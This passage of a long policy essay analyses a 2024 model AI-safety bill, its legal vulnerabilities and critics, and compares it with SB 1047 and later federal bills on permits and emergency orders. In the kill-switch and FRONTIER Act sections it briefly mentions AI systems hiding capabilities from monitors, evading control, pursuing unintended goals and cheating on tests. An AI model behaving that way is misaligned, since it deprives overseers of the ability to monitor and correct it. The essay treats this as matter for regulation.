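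Chilson's other objection concerning Congress's role was that the agency would fund itself through fees and fines. Several financial regulators already operate without an annual budget from Congress, including the Federal Reserve and the office that supervises national banks. In May 2024, five weeks after the Center launched its bill, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the Constitution allows the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to draw its funding from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual budget.

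Fines are more troubling than fees because of the incentive Chilson pointed out, but in *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980) the Supreme Court allowed a Labor Department office to receive penalties for child labour violations. It did so mainly because the officials had no personal stake in the money and a separate judge decided disputed cases. The arrangement Chilson described is therefore lawful, and he was right that it would weaken Congress's control over the agency. His claim that it shows "disdain for democratic checks and balances" would apply equally to the people who designed the country's bank regulators.

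The fees might not have covered the agency's costs, because few companies train frontier models. An agency that cost $100 million a year and handled 40 paying applications would have to charge an average of $2.5 million for each. Mowshowitz said that any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. If the fees were low enough to satisfy him, the agency would have needed many fines or an annual budget from Congress.

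### What judges could still do

The clause on major questions is the easiest to defend. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine and held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a vague provision of an old law to make the country's power plants shift away from coal. The drafters of the 2024 bill responded by including the clear authorisation that the Court had required.

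Mowshowitz disliked the tone of the paragraph, which he thought gave the agency as much freedom as possible until Congress passed another law. But he defended its purpose because he did not believe Congress could keep up with AI. The doctrine's supporters also have some reason to like the paragraph, since they say elected legislators should make the big decisions openly, and Congress would be doing that by passing it.

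Mark and Scher (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the government could restrict dangerous AI. They argue that the doctrine will require new legislation before any agency can run a permit system for AI models, though they are sympathetic to such a system. Scher works at MIRI, the organisation that Chilson used as his main example of extremism.

Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency without giving it an "intelligible principle" to follow. The bill is more open to this objection than one that gives an agency a short list of duties, because it lets the agency use "any and all" of its methods and requires judges to interpret the act broadly. Still, the Supreme Court has almost never struck down a law on this ground, and in June 2025 it rejected such a challenge to the fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. The phrase "reduce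 major security risks" would probably have satisfied the requirement.

The evidence standard is a more serious restriction. When someone challenges a federal rule, a judge normally asks whether the agency followed the right procedure, stayed within its powers and had sensible reasons. An agency that ignored important evidence can lose even if its rule might have been a good idea. Under Section 6, anyone challenging a stricter rule would have needed clear and convincing evidence that removing the rule was safe or that the Administrator had exceeded their authority.

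If the agency lowered a threshold without reading any of the comments it had received, a court would ordinarily send the rule back. Under the bill, the agency could argue that its carelessness did not matter and that the challenger still had to prove the lower threshold unnecessary. That would be very hard, because the agency's definition of a high-concern system included threats that nobody yet fully understood. Chilson's complaint that SB 1047 made developers prove a negative fits this clause better.

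Mowshowitz first thought a judge would laugh at the clause, and he was surprised when Gemini predicted that courts would respect it. He disliked the wording but defended the clause because it applied only to rules that made definitions or scoring stricter, and its two exceptions seemed reasonable to him. The second exception, which concerned whether the agency had exceeded its authority, would have helped companies more than the first. That is mostly a question of law, to which judges do not usually apply standards of evidence, so a company with a good argument about the agency's powers would have had a fair chance in court. Chilson added that the bill shortened the time for appeals, which would have given companies less time to prepare that argument.

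The 2024 bill left the Administrator free to tighten the requirements but demanded special findings before loosening them. One reader with some knowledge of legislation, commenting on Mowshowitz's review, remarked that this "is not how regulation usually works". Ordinarily, an agency that repeals a rule has to give reasons, as the Supreme Court held in 1983 after the Reagan administration tried to drop a rule on automatic seat belts and airbags without properly explaining why. In 2009, in *FCC v. Fox*, the Court added that an agency changing its policy need not show that its new reasons are better than its old ones.

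The bill's ratchet is unusual but has a precedent. Since 1987, Congress has forbidden the Energy Department to weaken an efficiency standard for household appliances once it is in place. That ratchet is stricter than the one in the 2024 bill, which let the agency loosen rules if it could justify doing so. But a ratchet does more harm where the regulator is likely to set its first rules badly. Engineers know how much electricity a refrigerator uses, whereas the bill's 10^24 threshold already seemed too low to Mowshowitz on the day he read it.

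### Asking courts to amend the law

The National Security Act of 1947 contains a typical severability clause, which says in one sentence that if any provision is invalid, the others remain in force (*50 U.S.C. § 3076*, Counsel Stack legal database).

The bill's version differed from this in two ways. It kept the rest of the act in force "except in so far as this would be counterproductive" for reducing major security risks. It also called for courts to amend an unconstitutional part if striking it would leave the act ineffective.

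Mowshowitz disliked the clause when he first read it but then persuaded himself to accept it. He pointed out in *RTFB* that the first change was weaker than an ordinary clause of this kind, since it told courts to strike down more of the act if a partly struck-down version would be dangerous. He defended the second change with the example of the Affordable Care Act. In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld that law's requirement to buy health insurance by treating the penalty as a tax. Mowshowitz thought that if the Court had refused to do this, it would have been sensible for the judges to turn the penalty into a real tax, provided Congress had given them permission in advance and could change the law again if it objected. He was not sure this was legal.

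Four justices in that case would have objected strongly. Their dissent, as Manheim (2023) recounts, accused courts that save part of a law of imposing a "new statutory regime" that Congress did not enact. Manheim thinks the dissent was fundamentally mistaken, but that its accusation is very hard to reject for anyone who accepts the usual view of severability. If judges may not keep half of a law when Congress would not have passed that half alone, they can hardly write new sections for it.

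Yet the Supreme Court has rewritten a statute in the name of severability. Gans (2012) describes *United States v. Booker*, a 2005 case in which the Court found the mandatory federal sentencing rules unconstitutional. The Court made them advisory and added a new standard for appeals, without asking whether Congress should have the first chance to write a replacement. Gans presents the case as a warning about how much power the doctrine gives judges, but the Center could have cited it as a precedent. The Center's clause would at least have given courts the congressional permission that the *Booker* majority had to infer.

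In practice, a court would probably have treated the instruction as evidence of what Congress wanted and made small repairs where it could. For example, if a judge found that the permit for releasing a model was unconstitutional because the agency could take as long as it liked to decide, the judge might have read the bill's 60-day period as a firm deadline and left the permit in place. Most judges would have refused to write a new scoring system, because that is a legislator's job. Mittelsteadt was right that the clause was strange, but it would have done much less to protect the bill from a constitutional challenge than his joke implied.

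### Is a permit for AI a prior restraint?

Mowshowitz did not really answer Duffield's charge that the entire permit system was an "abjectly unconstitutional" prior restraint. He complained that libertarians say such things about every bill, and wished for a critic who would attach probabilities to them. But critics who have often raised false alarms may still be right about this bill, and the charge has a basis in case law.

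The best-known case began in the 1990s with Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The government classed encryption software as a weapon under its export rules, so he needed a licence to publish his code. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. Three years later a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed with him that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a binding appeals court decision.

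Mark and Scher emphasise that the Ninth Circuit panel's reasoning was narrow. The panel did not extend its ruling to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads, and Bernstein's program was part of academic research. From this and later cases, they conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. The weights are billions of numbers that training produces and hardly anyone reads, so they look more like object code than like an essay. In 2001, another appeals court put a similar limit on code as speech in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. It held that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

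If Mark and Scher are right, Duffield's objection is much stronger against some of the bill's permits than others. The hardware permit and the chip registry have little to do with speech, and the permit to possess weights would probably survive too. Training is a mixed case, because it uses algorithms that someone wrote but consists mostly of running machines. The deployment permit is more vulnerable, because Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects what people write with the help of a language model. For the same reason, the misdemeanour for using a frontier model without a permit looks like one of the bill's weaker provisions.

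Even where the First Amendment applies, some prior restraints are legal. One of the two kinds that Mark and Scher distinguish, the classic prior restraint, is a direct ban on publishing something, such as the order the Nixon administration sought against newspapers that had the Pentagon Papers. Courts presume that these bans are unconstitutional and allow them only for a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat. Mark and Scher say a hypothetical scheme for classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint. The 2024 bill's ordinary rules included no such scheme, but an Administrator who used the open-ended emergency clause to stop scientists from publishing would have faced the same test.

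An administrative prior restraint is a licensing system with rules and appeals, and courts are more willing to accept it. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept a permit system for releasing AI models. They base the idea on how the government approves aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, where a company must show that its product is safe before selling it. If they are correct, Duffield was wrong to treat the permit requirement as enough to invalidate the bill.

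But they were discussing permit systems in general, and they stress that such a system has to be specific. The Supreme Court has shown the same concern in its licensing cases. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state board that approved films, it held that the censor must decide quickly, that a judge must be able to review the decision quickly, and that the censor must go to court and prove the case for a ban. The Court requires less of permits that have nothing to do with content, such as those for using a park, but their standards must still be clear enough for a judge to check. In 1988 it struck down an Ohio city's permit system for newspaper boxes on public pavements because the mayor could refuse a permit for almost any reason.

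The 2024 bill provided a 60-day period for decisions, an appeal board and a right to go to court, which is more than Bernstein got from the export office. But it anticipated that the agency might miss the deadline, and it put the burden of appealing on the company. The worst problem was the agency's discretion. The bill set no passing score and let the agency consider an applicant's "reputation" and its "willingness" to carry out its plans. Courts share Mowshowitz's worry that officials will use such discretion against people they dislike, and this is the most likely reason a judge would have struck down part of the bill.

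National security would have helped the government defend the bill in court. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, but it accepted Congress's judgement about the danger of China collecting data on Americans. The case supports the bill only somewhat, because the danger from a frontier AI model is more speculative, but it suggests that judges would respectfully consider any findings Congress made about the risk.

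On balance, Duffield identified a real weakness but greatly overstated it. A court might well have struck down the permit for deployment as the Center wrote it, especially for a developer who wanted to publish a model for anyone to use. A court would probably not have struck down the whole permit system, and Congress could have removed much of the legal risk by replacing the scoring with definite requirements.

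The Supreme Court has also changed the law on agencies since the Center wrote the bill. In June 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, it ended the 40-year-old practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The AI agency would have lost some arguments over the meaning of "major security risk" that it might have won before the ruling. It would have lost less than most agencies, because the Court said judges should respect a law that expressly gives an agency discretion, and this bill did so repeatedly. The day before *Loper Bright*, in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Court had held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties. Companies facing similar fines from the AI agency's own officials could also have demanded a jury, which would have slowed the collection of fines meant to help fund the agency.

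Mark and Scher expect administrative law to cause a permit system more trouble than the First Amendment will. Making a federal rule often takes a year or more, and they doubt that an agency working at that speed could keep up with AI. The drafters of Section 6 had the same worry. Its early start for urgent rules and its clear grant of authority would both have helped, without taking much power from Congress or the courts. The 20 per cent rule would have saved time only after Congress had voted against the agency.

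## Whether the bill speaks for the AI safety movement

Chilson treated the 2024 bill as evidence about a faction of effective altruism, and he expected SB 1047 to have a similar effect in California. He conflated what the Center's drafters wanted, what other AI safety groups wanted, and what each bill would have done if enacted.

The 2025 rewrite is the closest thing to a record of the drafters' bargaining, though their notes and early drafts might show more. For the other groups, the useful evidence would be endorsements of the bill, grants to promote it, and the groups' own proposals. A law's effect depends on its text and on how officials and judges use it, regardless of what its drafters intended. Neither bill took effect, so their effects can be judged only from their texts.

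### The Gladstone plan

On 11 March 2024 a small company called Gladstone AI released a 284-page action plan on the national security risks of advanced AI. The State Department had commissioned the plan but did not adopt it as policy. The plan proposed requiring government permission to train the most capable models, and suggested that officials consider making it illegal to publish those models' weights.

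The Center for AI Policy posted its own draft the same day. The center wrote that the bill corresponded to "Line of Effort 4" of Gladstone's plan, the part on a regulatory agency and a liability regime, and that it was proud to be working alongside Gladstone.

This helps Chilson, because it shows that the Center was not alone in wanting permits. But it also weakens his explanation of why anyone would want them. Gladstone, a government contractor writing about national security, had consulted more than 45 government offices, nonprofits and AI labs. People evidently reached similar conclusions without starting from the value of future lives. The Center also said it did not necessarily agree with everything in the plan, and it did not claim that Gladstone had approved the bill.

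The Center for AI Policy's launch announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), quoted only Green-Lowe and named no other organisation that supported the text, though advocacy groups usually publicise their allies when they have them.

### What other groups had proposed

Better evidence for Chilson's view appeared in January 2024, three months before the Center launched its bill. An anonymous writer, 1a3orn, collected AI safety groups' proposals and showed that several would have covered models that anyone could already download. 1a3orn was tired of hearing that the groups wanted to restrict only a few future models, and that talk of banning existing open models was a myth.

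| Group | Proposed limit | Existing open model above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 10^23 FLOP, 80 billion weights, or 70 per cent on the MMLU test | Llama 2 |
| The Future Society | 10^23 FLOP or 68 per cent on MMLU | Llama 2 |
| StopAI | 10^23 FLOP | Llama 2 |
| PauseAI | A set size, for example 1 billion weights | Llama 2 |
| Center for AI Policy | 3×10^24 FLOP or 85 per cent on MMLU | Falcon 180B |

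The groups proposed different rules for models above these limits. StopAI wanted no such models, open or closed, and PauseAI wanted developers to get approval before training them. The Center for AI Safety, in a comment to a federal agency, proposed duties that 1a3orn thought no developer could meet after publishing a model's weights. The Future Society, a think tank that advised European and American officials, wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model after release and monitor it continuously, neither of which is possible once the weights are public. 1a3orn also quoted Jeffrey Ladish, the head of a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, who had called on the government to stop the release of Llama 2.

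The Center for AI Policy's 10^24 threshold looks less unusual beside these numbers. The 2024 bill would have imposed no duties for the largest version of Llama 2, but that model was well above the limit the Center for AI Safety had suggested. On this point, the Center for AI Policy was among the milder groups on the list.

A commenter on the Center's launch post in 2023 explained why people who fear AI catastrophe tend to arrive at low thresholds. Suppose a model trained with 10^27 FLOP would be dangerous today, and better algorithms double what developers get from each operation every year. After ten years, they would get about a thousand times as much (2^10 is 1,024), so 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train the same dangerous model. A threshold meant to last therefore has to start low or keep falling. Several groups could reach this conclusion independently, and it gives critics some grounds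 for expecting the rules to reach ordinary developers eventually.

1a3orn's survey is limited evidence about the movement as a whole. 1a3orn was looking for groups that wanted such bans, called the list partial, and said that not every safety group wanted them, though "a disturbing number" did. Two of the groups, StopAI and PauseAI, were activist groups with little influence over legislation. The survey also covers only limits on models, so it doesn't show whether these groups would have supported the 20 per cent rule, the restrictions on judges or the long prison terms.

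Some positions also changed quickly. According to 1a3orn, the Center for AI Policy had said in an interview that nobody would be allowed to publish the weights of a model above its high-risk limit. The bill it launched in April forbade automatically ruling against open models, even if few of the largest could have passed. The Center for AI Safety moved much further. Within about a year of proposing a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, it was backing SB 1047, which set one a thousand times higher.

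If Scott Alexander is right, most of the movement had stopped asking for limits on open models by 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he wrote that most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral". He knew of none that made the issue a centrepiece of their activism, though a few had proposed policies that open models could not satisfy. Alexander considers himself part of the movement and is well placed to know, but his own neutrality is partly tactical. He doubts that open weights will be sustainable in the long run and expects governments to ban them after the first serious attack, so he would rather not spend political capital on a ban now. A critic could reasonably reply that such silence is weak evidence of what people in the movement want.

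### A divided community

The Center's staff came largely from the network that Chilson described. In its launch post, the Center for AI Policy (2023) listed a chief of staff who had worked on building the AI safety field, and two later employees had worked for the Center for AI Safety. The Center for AI Policy also hired people from outside that network. By 2025 its lobbyists included a former legislative director for a Republican congressman and a former adviser to a Democratic congresswoman, and its communications director had advised John McCain's presidential campaign.

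The Center announced its launch on LessWrong, a forum where people had discussed the dangers of AI for many years, and some of the harshest criticism came from other members. One described the forum as a "big tent" that included people who thought the risk of catastrophe was small or distant. The member complained that those who expected disaster soon were now pushing for rules that would destroy things the others valued, and were playing down the downsides. Another, who thought catastrophe quite likely, replied that people should speak more for themselves and less for "the AI safety community".

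The Center's replies in that discussion are also good evidence of its aims. It conceded that probably no model then available could cause a catastrophe. It had set its test-score limit just above Llama 2's score of 68.9 per cent because anyone who wanted a weaker model could use Llama 2 instead, and because it wanted the definition to include any model that might turn out to be dangerous. The drafters therefore covered harmless models deliberately.

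Other groups in Washington asked for less. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy focused on measures such as more money for NIST's voluntary standards and a publicly funded computing centre for academics. The Center itself also endorsed about a dozen moderate bills. It was the only organisation listed as a supporter of one that would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. Much of the movement did not lobby at all. Green-Lowe estimated that three people researched American AI governance for every one who advocated a policy.

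In his appeal for donations, he also called the Center one of very few organisations "able and willing to openly advocate for mandatory AI safety standards". The word "openly" can support Chilson too, since other groups may have privately agreed with the Center. But if almost no other group would publicly ask for mandatory standards of any kind, it is hard to treat a bill with four separate permits as the movement's programme.

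The 2024 bill would have let a company train a very large model with a permit, which is much weaker than the worldwide shutdown MIRI wants. The bill was also stricter than the voluntary standards that other groups wanted funded, so it did not represent either position.

### What the donors' refusals show

The Center was a small part of the field, with about ten employees and a budget of $1.6 million a year. Weiss-Blatt estimated that groups concerned with existential risk had received $1.6 billion from effective altruists, a thousand times the Center's annual budget, though her figure covers more than one year.

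For a while the Center had no trouble raising money. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a single half-hour video call. Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours finding each new employee and about one hour raising the money to pay that person for a year.

In 2025 the Center's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, Alexander and several others declined to support it. They told Green-Lowe that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that third parties had advised them against funding the Center. None gave him a specific criticism of its work.

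The refusals show that the movement's main funders did not consider the Center essential. Open Philanthropy alone could have paid the Center's whole budget without much difficulty. If these donors had seen the bill as their best statement of what Congress should do, they would probably not have let the only group promoting it close for lack of $1.6 million. This is evidence against the claim that the Center was the movement's legislative arm, at least by 2025.

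But the refusals do not show that the donors disliked the bill. They may have had doubts about the Center's management, or thought that a Republican Congress would never pass such a law. Some foundations also find it hard to give to a 501(c)(4). MIRI might have turned the Center down because the bill was too weak. The timing also counts against the idea that the text drove donors away, because the Center published it in the spring of 2024 and was still raising money easily that year.

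One reader of Green-Lowe's appeal warned others that large funders usually know more than the public and have strong reasons not to publish their criticisms. Another reader decided the Center was probably the best use of extra money in the field and gave it $10,000. The large funders' internal assessments would show what they thought of permits and emergency powers, but no funder has published one.

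### SB 1047 as introduced and as passed

Chilson wrote in Reason that SB 1047 "could have a similarly authoritarian effect" to the federal bill, despite its milder language. Most of this claim can be tested by comparing the text of the two bills. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (State of California, 2024), and it went to the governor in September as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024).

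| Subject | 2024 bill | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Four, for hardware, training, weights and deployment | None; developers judged the model's safety themselves | None; developers wrote and published a safety protocol |
| Threshold | Duties began at 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP, or similar performance | 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in computing costs |
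| Liability | Strict liability, with private lawsuits and punitive damages | The attorney general could sue and seek damages for people harmed | The attorney general could sue over a lack of reasonable care and seek punitive damages |
| Penalties | Fines, and prison terms of up to 25 years | Up to 10 per cent of development costs, or 30 per cent for repeat violations; perjury for false certificates | Up to 10 or 30 per cent of computing costs, after harm or an imminent threat; no crimes |
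| Emergencies | The government could halt AI work and seize weights | A state office advised the governor | No new powers |

Neither version of SB 1047 required a developer to ask permission. Under the first, a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as the ability to help significantly with a weapon of mass destruction. If so, the developer certified this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it could still train the model if it took the listed precautions and no unreasonable risk remained.

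Chilson described the bill incorrectly in several ways. He wrote that developers had to prove their product "could never be used" to cause critical damage, but the standard was whether they could reasonably exclude that possibility, and those who could not had another way to comply. He wrote that the Frontier Model Division could block a research proposal or attach conditions to it, but neither version gave the division that power. He also wrote that the bill would give the governor additional emergency authority. Under the first version, the division would advise the governor on emergencies, but its guidance would not change the governor's authority "in any way".

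Such mistakes were common. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had misstated how much confidence in safety the bill required, what its perjury clause meant, how far its shutdown requirement reached and which developers it covered.

Still, Chilson had more reason to worry about the first version than its defenders usually admit. Developers that could not certify their model as safe had to "implement all covered guidance", which included guidance from the Frontier Model Division, industry best practices and the work of standards bodies. A hostile division could therefore have written very demanding, nearly binding guidance without ever ruling on a particular project. Chilson was also right that a developer could face legal trouble later over a judgement it had made in good faith, because relying on an "unreasonable" safety determination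 was no defence. The attorney general would have had to sue, and a judge would have had the final say, but the risk might still have deterred some companies.

The first version of the bill could also have covered more models over time. It applied to any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. As algorithms improved, smaller and cheaper models would have reached that level, and the bill had no minimum cost to exclude them. Chilson's complaint that the division would set the threshold did not apply to this version. It better fits an amendment described in a mid-2024 California Assembly committee analysis, which would have let the division update the definition starting in 2027.

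The legislature fixed most of these problems before it passed the bill. It abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave fewer tasks to an existing state agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Chilson had predicted that "doomers" would staff the regulator, but the bill reserved one of the nine seats for an AI safety expert and others for the AI industry and the open-source community. Developers now had to "consider" official guidance instead of implementing it. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which explains the August version, notes that the legislature had also removed the bill's only criminal penalty, and that developers no longer had to be able to shut down copies of open models outside their control.

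Under the final text, Larkspur would have had no duties for its imaginary model, trained with 3×10^25 FLOP for about $52 million. The federal bill would have required four permits for it. If Larkspur had then trained a larger model with 2×10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $350 million at the same prices, the final text would have required it to publish a safety protocol, test the model, hire an auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. But Larkspur could have started training without anyone's approval. If it broke the rules and someone was hurt, the highest civil penalty for a first violation would have been about $35 million, plus any damages.

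The final version was stricter in one respect. The first version let a judge order a developer to delete its model only in response to harm or an imminent threat, though it was unclear whether that condition also applied to an order for a full shutdown. The final version let the attorney general seek an injunction over any violation, and it prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could therefore have stopped a release before anyone was hurt. Someone who shares Duffield's view of prior restraint would object to that power. But the state would first have had to persuade a judge, whereas under the federal bill the developer had to persuade the agency.

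Chilson's claim of a similar effect is therefore weak for the first version and mostly wrong for the one that passed. Enforcement of SB 1047 could have changed this judgement in either direction, for example if California's attorney general had sued over every disagreement about what was reasonable, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

The amendments to SB 1047 also provide evidence about the groups behind it, of a kind that the Responsible Advanced AI Act never produced. Chilson suspected these groups of hiding their aims in vague language. After the legislature removed the division, the binding guidance and the perjury clause, the Center for AI Safety's political arm still urged Newsom to sign the bill. People who mainly wanted an agency with wide discretion would have had much less reason to do that, although they might have accepted a weak law as a first step.

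After the veto, Encode, a youth-led group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, backed SB 53, a narrower California bill. SB 53 became law in 2025 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach, with similar bills in New York, Illinois and Michigan.

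## How the bill's powers compare with federal AI measures of 2024 to 2026

Chilson called the 2024 bill the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation he had read in his career. There was little in Congress to compare it with at the time, because the best-known federal proposals for controlling frontier models were still frameworks of one or two pages. Members of both parties have since written full bills with some of the same powers.

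In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators (one Republican, two Democrats and an independent) introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). Two House bills followed on 23 July 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were the lead sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The same month, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which deals with testing before release.

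| Bill | Who may act | Trigger | Duration | Review | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 bill (emergency powers) | The Administrator, then the president | A national security risk related to AI | Probably two months, then up to a year; longer only if Congress agrees | Courts, though stricter rules were hard to challenge | 25 years in prison |
| Romney's bill | An Under Secretary of Commerce | A review finds that a model poses weapons or cyber risks | No end date | Appeal to the Commerce Secretary; no clause on courts | 10 years in prison; $1 million a day |
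| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | A hearing first; a federal court only after a final order | 10 years in prison; $10 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary | A serious incident has already happened | No end date | A federal appeals court, within 60 days | $20 million a day; no prison |
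| Warner's bill | The National Security Agency tests; the attorney general enforces | A company plans to release a frontier model | Access at least 21 days before release | No special clause; seven days to correct a violation | At least $100,000 a day |

### Permission to release a model

The 2024 bill would have required developers to get the government's approval before training, possessing or releasing a high-concern model. None of the four later bills requires this.

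Romney's bill comes closest. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or designed for work in a dangerous field such as biology. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. The office could then have spent up to 90 days on a review and prohibited the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

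A permit system and a veto differ most when the government does nothing. Under the 2024 bill, a developer still had no permit if the agency missed its deadline. Under Romney's bill, the office "may" start a review but would not have to, and only models it had already prohibited were barred from release. As written, Romney's bill would apparently have let a company release its model during a review unless the Commerce Department used a separate power to set timelines, though the sponsors probably did not intend this.

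The office could also consider far fewer factors than the Center's agency. It could prohibit a model only because of the listed weapons and cyber risks, not because an official distrusted the company's owner or feared that the model might escape human control. This limit removes most of the discretion that worried Mowshowitz, but it also excludes one of the Center's main reasons for wanting a law.

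Romney's bill gave companies weaker appeal rights than the Center's bill. A company could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who had 90 days to decide. Romney's bill did not mention the courts, so a company would have had to rely on the general law on challenging federal agencies, whereas the Center's bill expressly let applicants go to court. Romney's definition of release included publishing open weights, so a veto would have applied to open models too.

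The chip rules were far milder. Owners of data centres with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second would have had to report their locations. That capacity equals about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at their theoretical maximum speed for ordinary training arithmetic, so Larkspur, with 8,000, would not have had to report. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have had to check the identities of foreign customers, but someone who gave a chip to a friend would not have had to file anything.

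Warner's bill requires a company to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, and to enter the model in a public registry. The bill's section on testing gives the government no power to block the release. The NSA can offer security guidance, which is voluntary under the bill. But the fine for failing to give access accrues for each day the model is on the market without that guidance, so a company in violation would have a strong reason to get it. To correct a violation, the company would have to withdraw the model and give the NSA access within seven days of a notice.

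Warner defines a frontier model by its capabilities rather than a FLOP threshold, so a small model with a dangerous skill would count. The definition also includes any model that someone "could" modify to perform well at dangerous tasks, which makes its scope uncertain. A new board of officials and outside experts would have to develop the tests.

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an outside verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it will do. Rep. Trahan's office describes these assessments as ongoing, and its summary includes no requirement that a release wait for the verifier's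 approval. The Center's 2025 bill would have made releases wait for approval. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and that report could lead to stronger action.

### Orders to stop

The Secretary could then issue an emergency order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by helping with a weapon, by committing what amounts to a serious crime or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. An order could stop a company from selling the model, using it internally, or training it.

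Suppose this law were in force and Larkspur had trained its larger imaginary model, with 2×10^26 FLOP. The Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0, after deciding that the danger is too close to allow any warning. Larkspur has until day 10 to ask for a hearing. If it waits until then, the Secretary has until day 40 to decide, and the order lapses on day 45 unless a final order has replaced it. If Larkspur applies on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order ends by day 38. At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

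No court can lift the provisional order during this time, unless Larkspur argues that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution. A final order lasts 90 days, and Larkspur can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which applies the ordinary test of whether the decision was arbitrary or unlawful. If Larkspur ignored the provisional order for all 45 days, the fine could reach $450 million, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

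The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is closer to the 2024 bill's than the critics' language in 2024 would suggest. Under the FRONTIER Act, one official can shut down a company's most valuable product for about six weeks before a judge may consider whether the evidence was good enough. Under the 2024 bill, the Administrator would probably have had about two months before needing the president's approval. The FRONTIER Act is looser on renewals, because the Secretary can extend a final order any number of times by making a new finding, without asking the president or Congress.

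But the Center's emergency powers were much broader. A FRONTIER order has to name a developer and its models, describe the danger and state what would end the order. To halt the whole industry, the Secretary would need a separate finding against each company. The FRONTIER Act doesn't authorize a general moratorium or seizures, and it has no open-ended clause like the one at the end of the Center's list of powers. Congress would also receive a copy of every order within three days.

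The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require companies to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their AI systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing to develop. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls after a "covered incident".

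The Secretary can act only after something has gone wrong, but the list of incidents is broad. It includes ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended behaviour, a system that hides its capabilities from its monitors, and any "loss-of-control scenario", which covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that definition might include a coding agent that cheats on its tests. However, the bill requires a proportionate response, so a court would presumably reject a full shutdown over something so small.

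A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington. The order has no end date, and the bill states no conditions for lifting it. *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Washington Examiner) gave the maximum fine as $20 million per violation, but the bill sets that figure for each day, so 60 days of noncompliance could cost $1.2 billion.

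### Which features reached Congress

Emergency orders, outside audits, and long prison terms for defying the government have all moved from the Center's bills into bipartisan bills. The maximum sentence in Romney's bill and the FRONTIER Act is ten years, which was the low end of the Center's felony sentences.

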